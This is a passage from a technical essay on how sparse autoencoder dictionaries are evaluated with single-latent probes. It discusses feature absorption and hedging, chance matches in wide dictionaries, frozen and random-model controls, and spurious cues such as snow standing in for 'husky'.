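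The model can still name the first letter of "short", so Chanin and colleagues looked for the latent that carries this information. They set each latent to zero in turn and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to its scores for the other letters. Latent 1085, the latent for "short", had by far the largest effect. When they removed only the part of it that lies along the linear probe's "starts with S" direction, the remainder no longer had a significant effect, so this latent carries the first letter as well. Its direction is only a fifth as similar to the probe's as latent 6510's is, but it fires about five times as strongly, so the two contribute similar amounts.

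The sparsity penalty explains why a dictionary would arrive at this arrangement. Let $s$ be a direction for "starts with S" and $t$ a direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. The activation vector is $s+t$ for "short" and $s$ for other words with that initial. Chanin and colleagues consider a family of dictionaries with two latents,

$$z_1=\mathrm{ReLU}\big((s-\delta t)\cdot x\big),\qquad z_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(t\cdot x),$$

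whose decoder directions are $s$ and $t+\delta s$. The number $\delta$ runs from 0, for no absorption, to 1, for complete absorption. On the word "short", $z_1=1-\delta$ and $z_2=1$, so the decoder rebuilds

$$(1-\delta)s+(t+\delta s)=s+t.$$

The reconstruction is perfect whatever the value of $\delta$, but the total activation on "short" is $2-\delta$. On other words with the same initial, $z_1$ is always 1 and $\delta$ has no effect. The penalty is therefore lowest at $\delta=1$, where the general latent does not fire on "short" at all. Gao and colleagues give the probe the latent's value from before the sparsity step, but that would not help in this idealised case. The general latent's value on "short" is already zero at that stage, the same as on a word that starts with another letter.

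Simulations with four known features gave the same result. An SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one could occur only alongside another. When the strength of the general feature varied, or when the specific feature sometimes occurred alone, absorption was often partial, meaning the general latent still fired when both features were present, but more weakly. A probe that treats latents as on or off, like the one in Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues' appendix, counts a weak firing as a full one, so partial absorption can leave its score unchanged.

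Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma-2-2B and their own for two other language models. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. They consider their counts conservative because they counted only cases in which the main latents are completely off and a single other latent has a dominant effect. Karvonen and colleagues later used a broader measure and found that absorption worsened in every type of dictionary as the number of latents grew from 4,000 to 65,000. The increase was small only in Matryoshka dictionaries, which contain a series of smaller dictionaries that must each reconstruct the activations on their own.

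Probe loss can therefore be lower for the less reliable dictionary. A latent that misses a fifth of its cases because of absorption has a loss of 0.270, while four latents that divide the concept cleanly have a loss of 0.598. Someone who used the first dictionary to flag every case of some behaviour would miss a fifth of them without warning, whereas with the second they could watch all four latents and miss none.

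Results for real dictionaries suggest a similar conflict. Among Karvonen and colleagues' dictionaries with 65,000 latents, the basic ReLU type achieved the best single-latent probing scores, at an L0 above 200, but every other type had less absorption than ReLU. The comparison is confounded because absorption also becomes less severe as L0 rises.

### Why changing the width does not solve the problem

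Absorption is worse in wide dictionaries, but narrow ones have a different fault. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that if a dictionary has too few latents for all the features, and the features are correlated, a latent for one feature also includes part of the direction of another. This is called feature hedging, and it comes from the reconstruction objective, because reconstructing two correlated features approximately can produce less error than reconstructing one exactly and ignoring the other.

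Their simplest example has two features and only one latent. The second feature occurs in a fifth of the cases where the first does, and never without it. After training, the latent pointed mostly along the first feature, but its cosine similarity with the second was about a quarter of its cosine similarity with the first. Scaled to length 1, such a latent would have a value of about 0.97 when the first feature occurs alone and 1.21 when both occur. Without noise, a probe that reads graded values could predict the first feature with a threshold below 0.97 and the second with a threshold between 0.97 and 1.21, so one mixed latent would have a near-perfect loss on both labels. The two levels would probably overlap in a language model, where features vary in strength, but the example shows that a latent with a low loss can still mix features.

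Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso looked for hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to trained dictionaries and continuing the training. If an old latent had mixed in part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's direction should shift accordingly. The shifts were much larger in narrow dictionaries, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer, but they occurred at every width from 128 to 65,536.

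In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether a dictionary of some width gives a complete set of indivisible latents. They moved latents between dictionaries of different sizes for GPT-2 small. Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768. Adding them to the smaller dictionary reduced its reconstruction error by almost 10 per cent, so it had been missing information. But other latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in smaller ones and seemed to combine them.

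They examined such combinations by training a second SAE on the latent directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into several directions, including ones for scientists, famous people, German topics and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of the parts picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. But the decomposition accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the latent directions.

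Leask and colleagues illustrate the incentive with coloured shapes. Suppose there are three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, needs two active latents to represent a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one. If all nine combinations are equally common, the balanced probe losses are as follows.

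| Label | Six latents | Nine latents |
|---|---|---|
| "Blue" | 0 | 0.561 |
| "Blue square" | 0.313 | 0 |

Each dictionary has the lower probe loss on labels that match its level of detail. Both describe the shapes completely, and a person could name every latent in either. The average loss would depend on how many labels of each kind the researchers happened to collect.

This may be why single-latent probing shows no simple relationship between dictionary width and probe performance. Leask and colleagues tested their GPT-2 small dictionaries, with widths from 768 to 98,304, on eight labelled datasets that include review sentiment and the language of a text. They found the relationship between width and accuracy "complex and dataset dependent". Their result is compatible with the general improvement with width that Gao and colleagues found on the same model, because an average over many tasks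 can improve while results for individual labels get worse. Unlike Gao and colleagues, they also measured accuracy instead of cross-entropy and used ReLU dictionaries.

### Features with more than one dimension

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argue that some features need several directions rather than one. They call a feature reducible if a rotation and a shift can separate it into two parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together, and irreducible otherwise. For example, latitude and longitude might be independent parts of a location, while breeds of dog might be parts that never occur together.

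Their best-known examples are from GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, where the activations for the days of the week lie in order around a circle, as do those for the months. Experiments that altered the activations of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that these models use the circles to calculate with days and months.

Two latents would be enough to rebuild any point in the plane of such a circle, but both would usually have to be active. The sparsity penalty discourages this, so a dictionary is likely to have many latents that point in different directions around the circle. Engels and colleagues found the circles by grouping latents with similar directions, rebuilding the activations from one group at a time, and looking at the shape of the result.

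A single-latent probe can achieve a low loss on concepts arranged in a circle without revealing the circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced, neighbours are 51 degrees apart. A latent that points towards Monday then has a value of 1 on Monday, 0.62 on Sunday and Tuesday, and less than zero on the other days, so one threshold separates Monday from the rest. Seven such latents would all have very low losses, but those losses would contain no information about the order of the days. A single latent can also fail to match a label. A latent in the plane of the months can pick out only months that are next to each other on the circle, so it could not identify the months with 31 days.

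Researchers now disagree about whether models represent the days of the week as a continuous ring or as separate states. Engels and colleagues reported that early times of day shift the representation towards the previous day and late times towards the next, which suggests a continuous ring. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found something closer to seven separate states. When they moved an early-layer activation of Llama-3.1-8B around the ring in equal steps, the model's later activations and output changed slowly near each day and rapidly in between. Activations from ordinary web text also clustered around the seven days, leaving the spaces between them empty.

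Gupta and colleagues did observe the shifts with time of day, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. When the researchers moved the representation of a day partway towards its neighbour, the model's predicted hour hardly changed. Moving it the same distance along a direction outside the ring, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

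If they are right, "Monday" is a good label for this model, and one latent per day describes it reasonably well. The model represents clock time mostly along a separate direction, almost perpendicular to the plane of the days, so a label for late Monday evening would not correspond to a point between Monday and Tuesday on the ring.

### Allowing the probe more latents

One response to these problems is to let the probe use more than one latent. This works well for clean splits. When four latents divide a concept evenly, the best loss falls from 0.598 with one latent to 0.477 with two, 0.313 with three and zero with four. Karvonen and colleagues allow one, two or five latents and connect the choice to the purpose of the test. A single latent per concept is ideal for human interpretability, but a model's representation of a concept may be spread over several latents. They mainly analyse the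 single-latent version. Klotz and colleagues instead match labels to groups of latents.

Adding latents to the probe helps much less with absorption. Suppose a general latent misses a fifth of a concept's cases, and twenty specific latents each cover 1 per cent of the concept's cases in its place. Adding one specific latent to the probe lowers the loss only from 0.270 to 0.261, and it takes all twenty to remove the remaining error.

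However, the larger probe no longer tests isolation. In the example of the coloured shapes, both dictionaries can reach a loss of zero on both labels with three latents. The six-latent dictionary combines "blue" and "square" to identify a blue square, while the nine-latent dictionary adds up its three blue shapes to identify blue. The scores therefore no longer show which dictionary has a latent for "blue". At the extreme, a probe on all the raw channels measures only linear recoverability, which can be measured without a dictionary. A low loss with five latents also doesn't show whether the five have anything in common. For the label "dog", they could be latents for five breeds, or one imperfect dog latent and four others that happen to correct its errors.

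Reporting the loss at several values of $k$ is more informative than choosing one. A steep fall between one latent and four suggests that the concept is split across a few latents. If the loss is high at every $k$ and a linear probe on the full activations also fails, the model probably does not represent the label linearly. Absorption would produce a slow decline over many latents, but so would a concept spread thinly over the whole dictionary. Larger groups also make it easier to find a good match by luck, because there are far more candidates to search. For example, 8,192 latents form more than 33 million pairs.

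## Matches that arise by chance in a large dictionary

The third premise, that the match is not luck, is in doubt because even a search over single latents has thousands or millions of candidates.

### Where a one-latent probe gets its freedom

A single-latent probe has only two fitted numbers, so most of its flexibility comes from the choice of latent. Choosing one of 8,192 latents takes 13 bits, or 13 yes/no answers, and choosing one of 16 million takes about 24 bits.

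*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* illustrates how much the choice of latents matters. On the language model Pythia-160M, probes using 20 latents selected for their mutual information with the label were about 74 per cent accurate on new texts, while probes using 20 active latents picked at random were about 48 per cent accurate. Uniform guessing would give about 35 per cent. Using a single selected latent gave almost 56 per cent, which is still better than using 20 random ones.

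Earlier researchers worried instead that a probe with many parameters might learn the task from its training examples rather than reveal what the representation contains. Many of their probes were small neural networks that read a whole representation. To measure this problem, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared a probe's accuracy on a real task with its accuracy on a control task, and called the gap the probe's selectivity. One real task was to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so a probe could only do well by memorising each word's tag.

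A linear probe was 97.2 per cent accurate on the real task and 71.2 per cent accurate on the control, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes scored nearly the same on the real task, even though the second could memorise almost any set of tags.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that if a representation records the identity of its word, it already contains what a probe needs to solve the control task, so success on that task is not entirely due to the probe. A control also has to match the shortcut that researchers are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies probes on activations taken from different positions in a model's written reasoning. Success was more common at some positions than at others, so a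 probe could score well just by recognising the position. One of the controls therefore shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, and all 50 of the main probes beat it.

A single-latent probe would have high selectivity by Hewitt and Liang's standard, because its two parameters cannot store a separate answer for each of thousands of words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. That is too generous for a dictionary if the control uses only the latent already selected as the best. A fair control has to repeat the search by shuffling the labels, testing all the latents again, and recording the best loss.

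### Luck in the sample

Suppose that a dictionary has 8,192 latents whose values are pure noise, and that researchers test it on 100 pictures, half of them with dogs. Over endless pictures no latent would correlate with the label. In a sample of 100, a typical latent has a correlation of about 0.1 in one direction or the other, and a few have much larger ones. If $p$ is the number of latents and $n$ the number of pictures, the largest correlation is roughly

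$$r_{\max}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\ln p}{n}},$$

which is 0.42 here. The approximation is slightly too high for so small a sample, and the typical maximum is nearer 0.38. A probe fitted to the winning latent has a loss of about 0.62 on these pictures, against a chance level of 0.693. This is sampling luck.

A correlation of $r$ lowers the loss by about $r^2/2$, so the best chance match among $p$ latents on $n$ examples lowers it by roughly $(\ln p)/n$. The numerator is the 13 bits from before, expressed in natural logarithms. Doubling the size of the dictionary therefore increases this reduction very little, while using ten times as many examples cuts it to a tenth. A search through 16 million noise latents with 10,000 examples would lower the loss by less than 0.002.

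Testing on held-out data removes this kind of luck. On new pictures, the winning noise latent would have an expected loss of about 0.78, which is worse than chance because the probe makes confident predictions from noise. But the new inputs must be independent of the old ones. If 10,000 tokens are all occurrences of 100 words, and the label depends only on the word, the effective sample size is 100. Further occurrences of those words would reproduce the same chance match, so researchers have to hold out whole words.

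In the smallest tasks of Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues, a label has 50 positive images, which leaves only 15 images for choosing among the 20 candidate latents and 15 for the final score. The final 15 play no part in the choice, so luck in the search cannot lower the expected score. But a score from so few images is imprecise. For Latent A, which has an expected loss of 0.477, the standard error would be about 0.10. With only 15 images to choose by, the procedure will also sometimes miss the best of the 20 latents.

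Such errors largely cancel when Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues average over 432 labels, and their averages have standard errors of about 0.005. Their lowest average, 0.49, is too far below 0.693 for sampling error to explain.

Another statistical method for limiting false matches, called knockoffs, creates a synthetic copy of each latent that mimics its relationships with the other latents but has no link of its own to the label. A latent counts as a discovery only if it is clearly more strongly associated with the label than its copy is. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied knockoffs to 512 of the most active latents in a dictionary for Pythia-70M, with sentiment as the label. With the method set to allow about one false discovery in ten, 129 latents passed. The guarantee on that rate depends on modelling the latents' values as Gaussian, which is a rough fit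 for values that are mostly zero.

If the result is even approximately right, about a quarter of these latents have a real correlation with sentiment. It is very unlikely that they all represent sentiment, so a real correlation is only weak evidence of what a latent represents.

### Luck in the directions

If a dictionary has enough directions, some will lie close to a concept's direction by chance, even if training did not put them there. Testing on held-out data does not rule out these matches, because the directions do carry information about the label, on new inputs as well.

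An idealised example shows how accurate a chance match can be. Suppose a model with 2,304 dimensions represents sentiment along one direction, favourable and hostile reviews are ten standard deviations apart along it, and the remaining variation is equal in all directions. A typical random direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with the sentiment direction, so the two groups are only 0.2 standard deviations apart along it, and the best threshold classifies 54 per cent of reviews correctly. Among 73,728 random directions, the closest has a similarity of about 0.09, which puts the groups 0.9 standard deviations apart and raises accuracy to about 67 per cent. This accuracy also holds on new reviews.

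Coverage is easier if real activations vary mainly within a smaller number of dimensions, because the parts of a random direction outside those dimensions barely affect its value. *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization* (2022) makes deliberate use of this. It draws random directions in a network's activation space, screens them for concepts much as a geneticist screens genes for links to a disease, and limits the share of false discoveries. The limit guards against sampling luck, so a direction that passes is a real predictor even though nobody trained it to be one.

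Measuring how much a large dictionary benefits from chance matches requires comparing it with a dictionary that has the same number of latents but less opportunity to learn. Gao and colleagues' comparison with the model's raw channels cannot measure this benefit because there are far fewer channels than latents.

### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues built such controls in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They first used artificial data to test whether good reconstruction implies that a dictionary has found the right features. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and summed about 20 of them to create each activation vector. They then trained four types of dictionary with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, the correct values for the data. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some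 decoder direction was above 0.8.

When all features were equally common, three types (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost no features; BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200. TopK, the fourth type, recovered 99.9 per cent, so the features were recoverable. When some features were far more common than others, as in real models, all four types explained about 71 per cent of the variance. The first three recovered 7 to 9 per cent of the features and TopK 43 per cent, nearly always the most common ones. Benchmark labels tend to name common properties such as language or sentiment, so such a dictionary might do well on them while missing most of what the model represents.

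The features in this test occurred independently, which Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic, but they argue that correlations would only make recovery harder. They also ran the same four dictionary types on SynthSAEBench, where features are correlated, and TopK again came closest to the true directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who designed that benchmark, obtained their best probing score with a Matryoshka dictionary. The two groups used different measures, but their results suggest that the ranking of types depends partly on how researchers train the dictionaries.

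For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary dictionaries and three frozen baselines on the same data, with the same settings.

- In the frozen decoder, the latents' directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting value must stay at 0.8 or more.
- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine what each latent responds to stay random. Training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

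They trained dictionaries with 73,728 latents on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B, and dictionaries with 131,072 latents on layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, using 500 million tokens of web text for each. For the single-latent test, they used the tasks and selection rule from Karvonen and colleagues' benchmark. The table gives the accuracies of BatchTopK dictionaries at an L0 of 160, averaged over three training runs. Where they tried two ways of drawing the random weights, it shows the better result.

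| Dictionary | Gemma, layer 12 | Gemma, layer 19 | Llama, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.721 | 0.806 | 0.766 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.692 | 0.730 | 0.709 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.659 | 0.758 | 0.752 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.638 | 0.722 | 0.713 |

The headline comparison, 0.69 against 0.72, is between the frozen decoder and the fully trained dictionary on layer 12. Chanin found that scores on this benchmark vary more between repeated runs than researchers assume, so a gap this small should be treated with caution. The baselines also came close to the trained dictionary on other measures. On layer 12, a language model used short descriptions of latents to predict when they would fire, with an accuracy of 0.90 for the trained dictionary and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. In a test of editing facts through the latents, such as changing the country Paris is in to Japan without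 changing the language its people speak, the trained dictionary scored 0.72 and the soft-frozen one scored 0.73.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that dictionary size alone can inflate probing scores, because some of tens of thousands of latents will inevitably correlate with a concept. The frozen encoder is the best evidence for this, because the probe reads only the encoder's values. A frozen decoder doesn't randomise those values. The encoder can still learn, so its latents may come to respond to meaningful properties even though their decoder directions are arbitrary.

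The soft-frozen decoder also leaves considerable room for learning. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting value can still reach 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that value, compared with about 0.09 for the best of 73,728 random directions. Korznikov and colleagues put the chance that any starting direction is within reach of a given feature at below 1 in 10³¹⁵, but their calculation concerns only exact matches. They also observed that one ordinary dictionary achieved most of its reconstruction quality in the first 5 per cent of training, while most of its decoder directions had hardly moved. However, even a small change in direction may substantially change what a latent responds to.

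With a frozen encoder, a random projection fixes the order in which each latent ranks the inputs. This control still scored 0.638 on layer 12, where chance is 0.50. One dictionary whose training failed completely also scored 0.50. The frozen encoder achieved 62 per cent of the trained dictionary's advantage over chance on layer 12, 73 per cent on layer 19 of Gemma and 80 per cent on Llama. Chance matches in a large dictionary appear to account for most of the accuracy above chance in this test, but the trained dictionary still scores 0.05 to 0.08 higher than the control.

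Korznikov and colleagues overstate their probing results when they say that the baselines "match" trained dictionaries. In their own tests, the trained dictionary did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons. The other nine are weak evidence of equality, because tests on three runs can easily miss a real difference. With five latents in the probe, the gap between the trained BatchTopK dictionary and its best baseline ranged from 3.0 to 7.9 per cent.

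They present their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not as a verdict against sparse autoencoders. They hypothesize that a nearly random decoder can do so well because the encoder learns to select useful combinations from a large random set, but they do not claim to have confirmed this. Since they measured accuracy, their gaps do not translate directly into differences in cross-entropy.

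### What a good score from a random dictionary means

These results could mean that the metric is broken, since it gives good scores to dictionaries that have learned little. The scores could also be correct. A trained language model already organises its activations so that sentiment or topic is easy to read from them, and even a random projection preserves some of that organisation.

Good evidence supports the second response. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a linear probe for each of the 4,096 most common features in SynthSAEBench's artificial activations. The probes had an average F1 score of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best dictionary. The activations therefore contained information that dictionary training had not made available in single latents.

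*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) tests a dictionary that needs no training because it comes directly from the unembedding matrix, the weights that a language model uses to turn its final activations into scores for the next token. On Gemma 3-4B, this dictionary achieved 92 to 100 per cent of a trained SAE's above-chance accuracy in sparse probing, and it matched the SAE when the probe could use 50 latents. Its directions are not random, since they come from the model's trained weights, but the result is further evidence that much of a probing score is due to the model.

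The two responses are compatible because they concern different claims. If someone only needs a latent that predicts sentiment, a latent from a frozen dictionary with the same held-out loss is just as good. The claim that dictionary training has found the model's features should be judged by how much the trained dictionary outperforms a frozen one of the same size. Klotz and colleagues subtract an untrained dictionary's score for a similar purpose.

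Gao and colleagues observed that probe loss fell during training. Because the number of latents was fixed, that fall also measures the gain from training the dictionary, which can't be determined from the final loss alone.

### Dictionaries for models that have learned nothing

Researchers can also randomise the language model instead of the dictionary. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of them. In one version they replaced all the weights with random numbers of similar size. In another they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, and randomised everything else. A third was the model before training. As a control, they also gave the trained model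 fresh random noise in place of each token, so no token had a consistent representation.

A language model then described each latent and used the description to predict which tokens would activate it. For the larger models, the trained and randomised versions had similar scores, while the noise control scored near chance. The scores alone were therefore not enough to tell which dictionaries came from trained models.

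In a randomised model, a typical latent responded to only one or a few tokens, whereas latents in the later layers of a trained model responded to a wider variety, as one would expect of more abstract properties. A latent that fires on a single token is easy to describe, so it gets a high score although it reflects nothing the model has learned.

Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why random networks produce such latents. Text may already consist of sparse features, and a random layer may preserve them. If an input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a list of feature values that are mostly zero and the columns of $D$ are the features' directions, then multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

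$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

The directions have changed, but the same few features are active, and a dictionary can still find them. Random networks may also make their inputs sparser. In experiments with small random networks, Heap and colleagues found some support for both explanations and did not decide between them. They stress that dictionaries for trained models may well capture more than those for random ones, and claim only that average description scores do not show this.

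Those scores differ from probe losses because a description can be accurate whatever the latent responds to, whereas a low probe loss requires a latent that fits a label chosen in advance. Karvonen and colleagues compared dictionaries for the final and randomly initialised versions of Pythia-1B on their benchmark, which includes sparse probing. The trained model's dictionaries generally scored significantly higher. The one exception was a metric of how much removing latents lowers the accuracy of other probes. That comparison is misleading because those probes were much less accurate on the random model to begin with. Karvonen and colleagues add that most of their metrics are meant for comparing dictionaries on the same model.

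A random model's performance also depends on the label. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe identified parts of speech with 96.3 per cent accuracy from a version of ELMo whose context-processing layers were untrained, compared with 97.2 and 96.6 per cent for the two trained layers. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so knowing the word is almost enough to identify it. A label such as "this text is in French" may be similar, because a few common words can identify the language. For such labels, a low probe loss is weak evidence that the model has learned the concept.

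Each control therefore addresses a different alternative explanation of a good score.

| Control | What changes | Explanation that a clear win over the control rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out inputs | The final score uses new inputs | The match was an accident of the sample |
| Shuffled labels, with a new search | Labels lose their link to the inputs | A search this large finds such a match in noise |
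| Random label for each word | Labels depend only on the word | The probe memorised the words |
| Frozen encoder | What each latent responds to stays random | Any dictionary of this size would score as well |
| Random model | The language model has learned nothing | The label was easy to read from the input itself |

The held-out-input control is the only one in the table that requires the score merely to beat chance. Some mistaken matches would pass all five controls. For example, a latent for medical topics might predict the label "nurse" in new biographies better than any latent in a frozen dictionary and have no counterpart in a random model, yet activate just as strongly for surgeons.

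## Does a latent that predicts a concept mean that concept?

None of those controls rules out the medical latent that predicts "nurse". That latent does not stand for nurses, even though its match with the label is not an accident of the sample or the dictionary's size. A latent predicts a label if its value helps to forecast the annotation on some set of inputs, but to mean the concept, it must keep tracking the concept when the things that usually accompany it are missing. The fourth premise equates predicting the label with meaning it, despite this difference.

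### A snow latent that scores well on "husky"

For example, *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) trained a classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

The example is simpler for a dictionary if we reverse the roles and suppose that huskies usually appear in snow. Our hypothetical dataset has 2,000 photographs, half of them of huskies. There is snow in 90 per cent of the husky photographs and 5 per cent of the others, and one latent fires exactly when there is snow.

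| Photograph | Number | Snow latent | Ideal husky latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky, snow | 900 | On | On |
| Husky, no snow | 100 | Off | On |
| No husky, snow | 50 | On | Off |
| No husky, no snow | 950 | Off | Off |

The snow latent's loss on the label "husky" is 0.263. The search would select it only if no other latent in the dictionary had a lower loss, and an ideal husky latent would have a loss of zero. But a latent that fires on four in five huskies, and on nothing else, has a loss of 0.270, so the search would select the snow latent over this fairly good husky latent.

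A collection of summer photographs would expose the mistake, but held-out photographs from the original collection would not, because snow appears with huskies just as often in them. If half of the summer photographs showed huskies and none showed snow, the probe fitted on the original collection would give every husky photograph a probability below 10 per cent of showing a husky. Its loss would be 1.23, far worse than guessing.

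For the latent to mean "husky", it would have to fire on huskies without snow and not fire on snow without huskies. Its activation would also have to change when only the dog changes, for instance when someone edits a photograph to replace the husky with a poodle and leaves the snowy yard alone. If the researchers have collected the 150 photographs on which the two latents disagree, those are enough to check the first two conditions. The edit matters because those photographs only test for snow, and the latent might track another cue that nobody thought of. A latent for pine trees, for example, might do well on both snow tests, but its activation would not change when the poodle replaced the husky.

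The meaning people claim for a latent determines which changes to the input it should keep firing through. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a latent for a grammatical contrast should keep tracking it across different words, whereas a latent for a particular word need not keep firing when that word is replaced. If a latent stopped firing once the husky was removed, that would support the description "husky" and count against "snow".

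### How far cues alone can carry a probe

The numbers in the husky example are invented. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) measured how well real probes can do on cues alone in *Probing the Probes*. They used ResNet50, an image classifier, and 148 object labels. For "horse", they trained an ordinary linear probe on 50 pictures with horses and 50 without. Then they collected 50 horse-free pictures that this probe had mistaken for horses, and trained a second probe to tell those pictures from other horse-free ones.

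The second probe's training data contained no horses. Probes trained this way still distinguished pictures with the object from pictures without it with 74 per cent accuracy on average, against 81 per cent for ordinary probes. Guessing gives 50 per cent, so probes trained without the concept kept about three quarters of the ordinary probes' advantage over guessing. The two kinds of probe also pointed in similar directions, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.62. Probes for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that share a setting, had a similarity of 0.44.

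Some of the mistaken pictures may have shown animals that look like horses. If so, the second probe learned something about the shape of a horse as well as about fields and fences. These were also full linear probes, which can add up many weak cues, whereas a single-latent probe can use a cue only if some latent carries it. The experiment doesn't show how often the best latent for a label is a snow latent, but it does show that the best latent could be one even when accuracy on ordinary photographs is good.

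There is a theoretical reason why a dictionary might have a clean latent for the cue and none for the concept. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, write an activation as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g,$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a stable cue and $g$ is a random vector, of length about 1, spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions. Their cue is a word such as "wait", and the spread-out part is the reasoning that the word accompanies. In the husky example, the cue would be snow and the rest would be the many poses, coats and angles in which a husky can appear.

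Suppose that the dictionary has a latent for every one of these directions, and that the sparsity penalty has strength $\lambda$. The best sparse code then shrinks every coordinate by $\lambda/2$ and sets to zero any coordinate smaller than that. With $a=b=1$ and $\lambda=0.4$, the cue keeps 80 per cent of its size. If the other part is spread over 4 directions, it keeps about half of its energy (its squared length). If it is spread over 100, a typical coordinate is only 0.1, below the cut of 0.2, and about 1 per cent of the energy remains. In general, Ma and colleagues prove that the energy that remains is on average at most

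$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u},\qquad u=\frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b},$$

which shrinks very fast as $k$ grows. They offer the calculation as motivation, not as a model of how dictionaries train. It depends on the concept being spread out. If a network stores "husky" along one direction, the penalty treats it no worse than snow.

### Changing only the attribute

Klotz and colleagues built a test for the problem in the husky example. They trained four types of dictionary (TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU) at six widths from 128 to 4,096. The dictionaries decompose image embeddings, the vectors that CLIP and DINOv2 use to summarise a whole picture. The labels were 312 bird attributes, such as a striped breast, from the CUB photograph dataset, and 80 kinds of object from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes.

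They first match latents to labels, treating each latent as either on or off. In one-to-one matching, each attribute gets the latent with the highest F1 score. They also match each attribute to a small group of latents, which counts as on whenever any member is on. A greedy procedure builds the group by picking the latent that fits the label best, removing the cases that latent covers, and looking for the latent that best fits the remaining cases. It stops when another member would no longer raise the group's F1 score or when the group reaches a set size, usually three.

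To choose the latents in a group, they recommend $F_{0.5}$, a variant of F1 that gives more weight to precision. A latent with perfect precision and 50 per cent recall has the same F1 as one with 50 per cent precision and perfect recall (0.67), but their $F_{0.5}$ scores are 0.83 and 0.56. Favouring precision makes sense for groups because a latent added later can catch cases that earlier ones missed, but can't remove their false positives.

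Klotz and colleagues correct for chance matches by subtracting the score that an untrained dictionary with random weights gets under the same matching procedure. This untrained score rose steadily with dictionary width on both collections and for both vision models, which confirms that the correction is necessary.

The second part of the test uses pairs of pictures. For birds, they took 33 species and 45 attributes from *SUB* (2025), a set of generated pictures that give familiar birds unusual attributes, such as a European goldfinch with a black crown. The pictures in *SUB* show different birds, but the test needs the same bird before and after a change. They therefore had an image generator edit one attribute of a photograph, for example turning a plain breast into a spotted one, and kept 2,933 pairs as a set called synCUB. For everyday scenes, they only removed objects, because adding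 them could produce implausible pictures, such as a car in a kitchen. This gave 2,534 pairs, called synCOCO.

The score for these pairs compares a group's state before and after the edit. Let $z_i$ be 1 if latent $i$ is on in the original picture and 0 if it is off, and let $z_i'$ be its state in the edited one. If $I_{\text{add}}$ is the group matched to the attribute that the edit adds, and $I_{\text{rem}}$ the group matched to the attribute that it removes, then

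$$\delta_{\text{add}}=\max_{i\in I_{\text{add}}} z_i'-\max_{i\in I_{\text{add}}} z_i,\qquad
\delta_{\text{rem}}=\max_{i\in I_{\text{rem}}} z_i'-\max_{i\in I_{\text{rem}}} z_i.$$

Each of these is 1 if the group switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if it stays the same. Averaging over all pairs gives $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$, and

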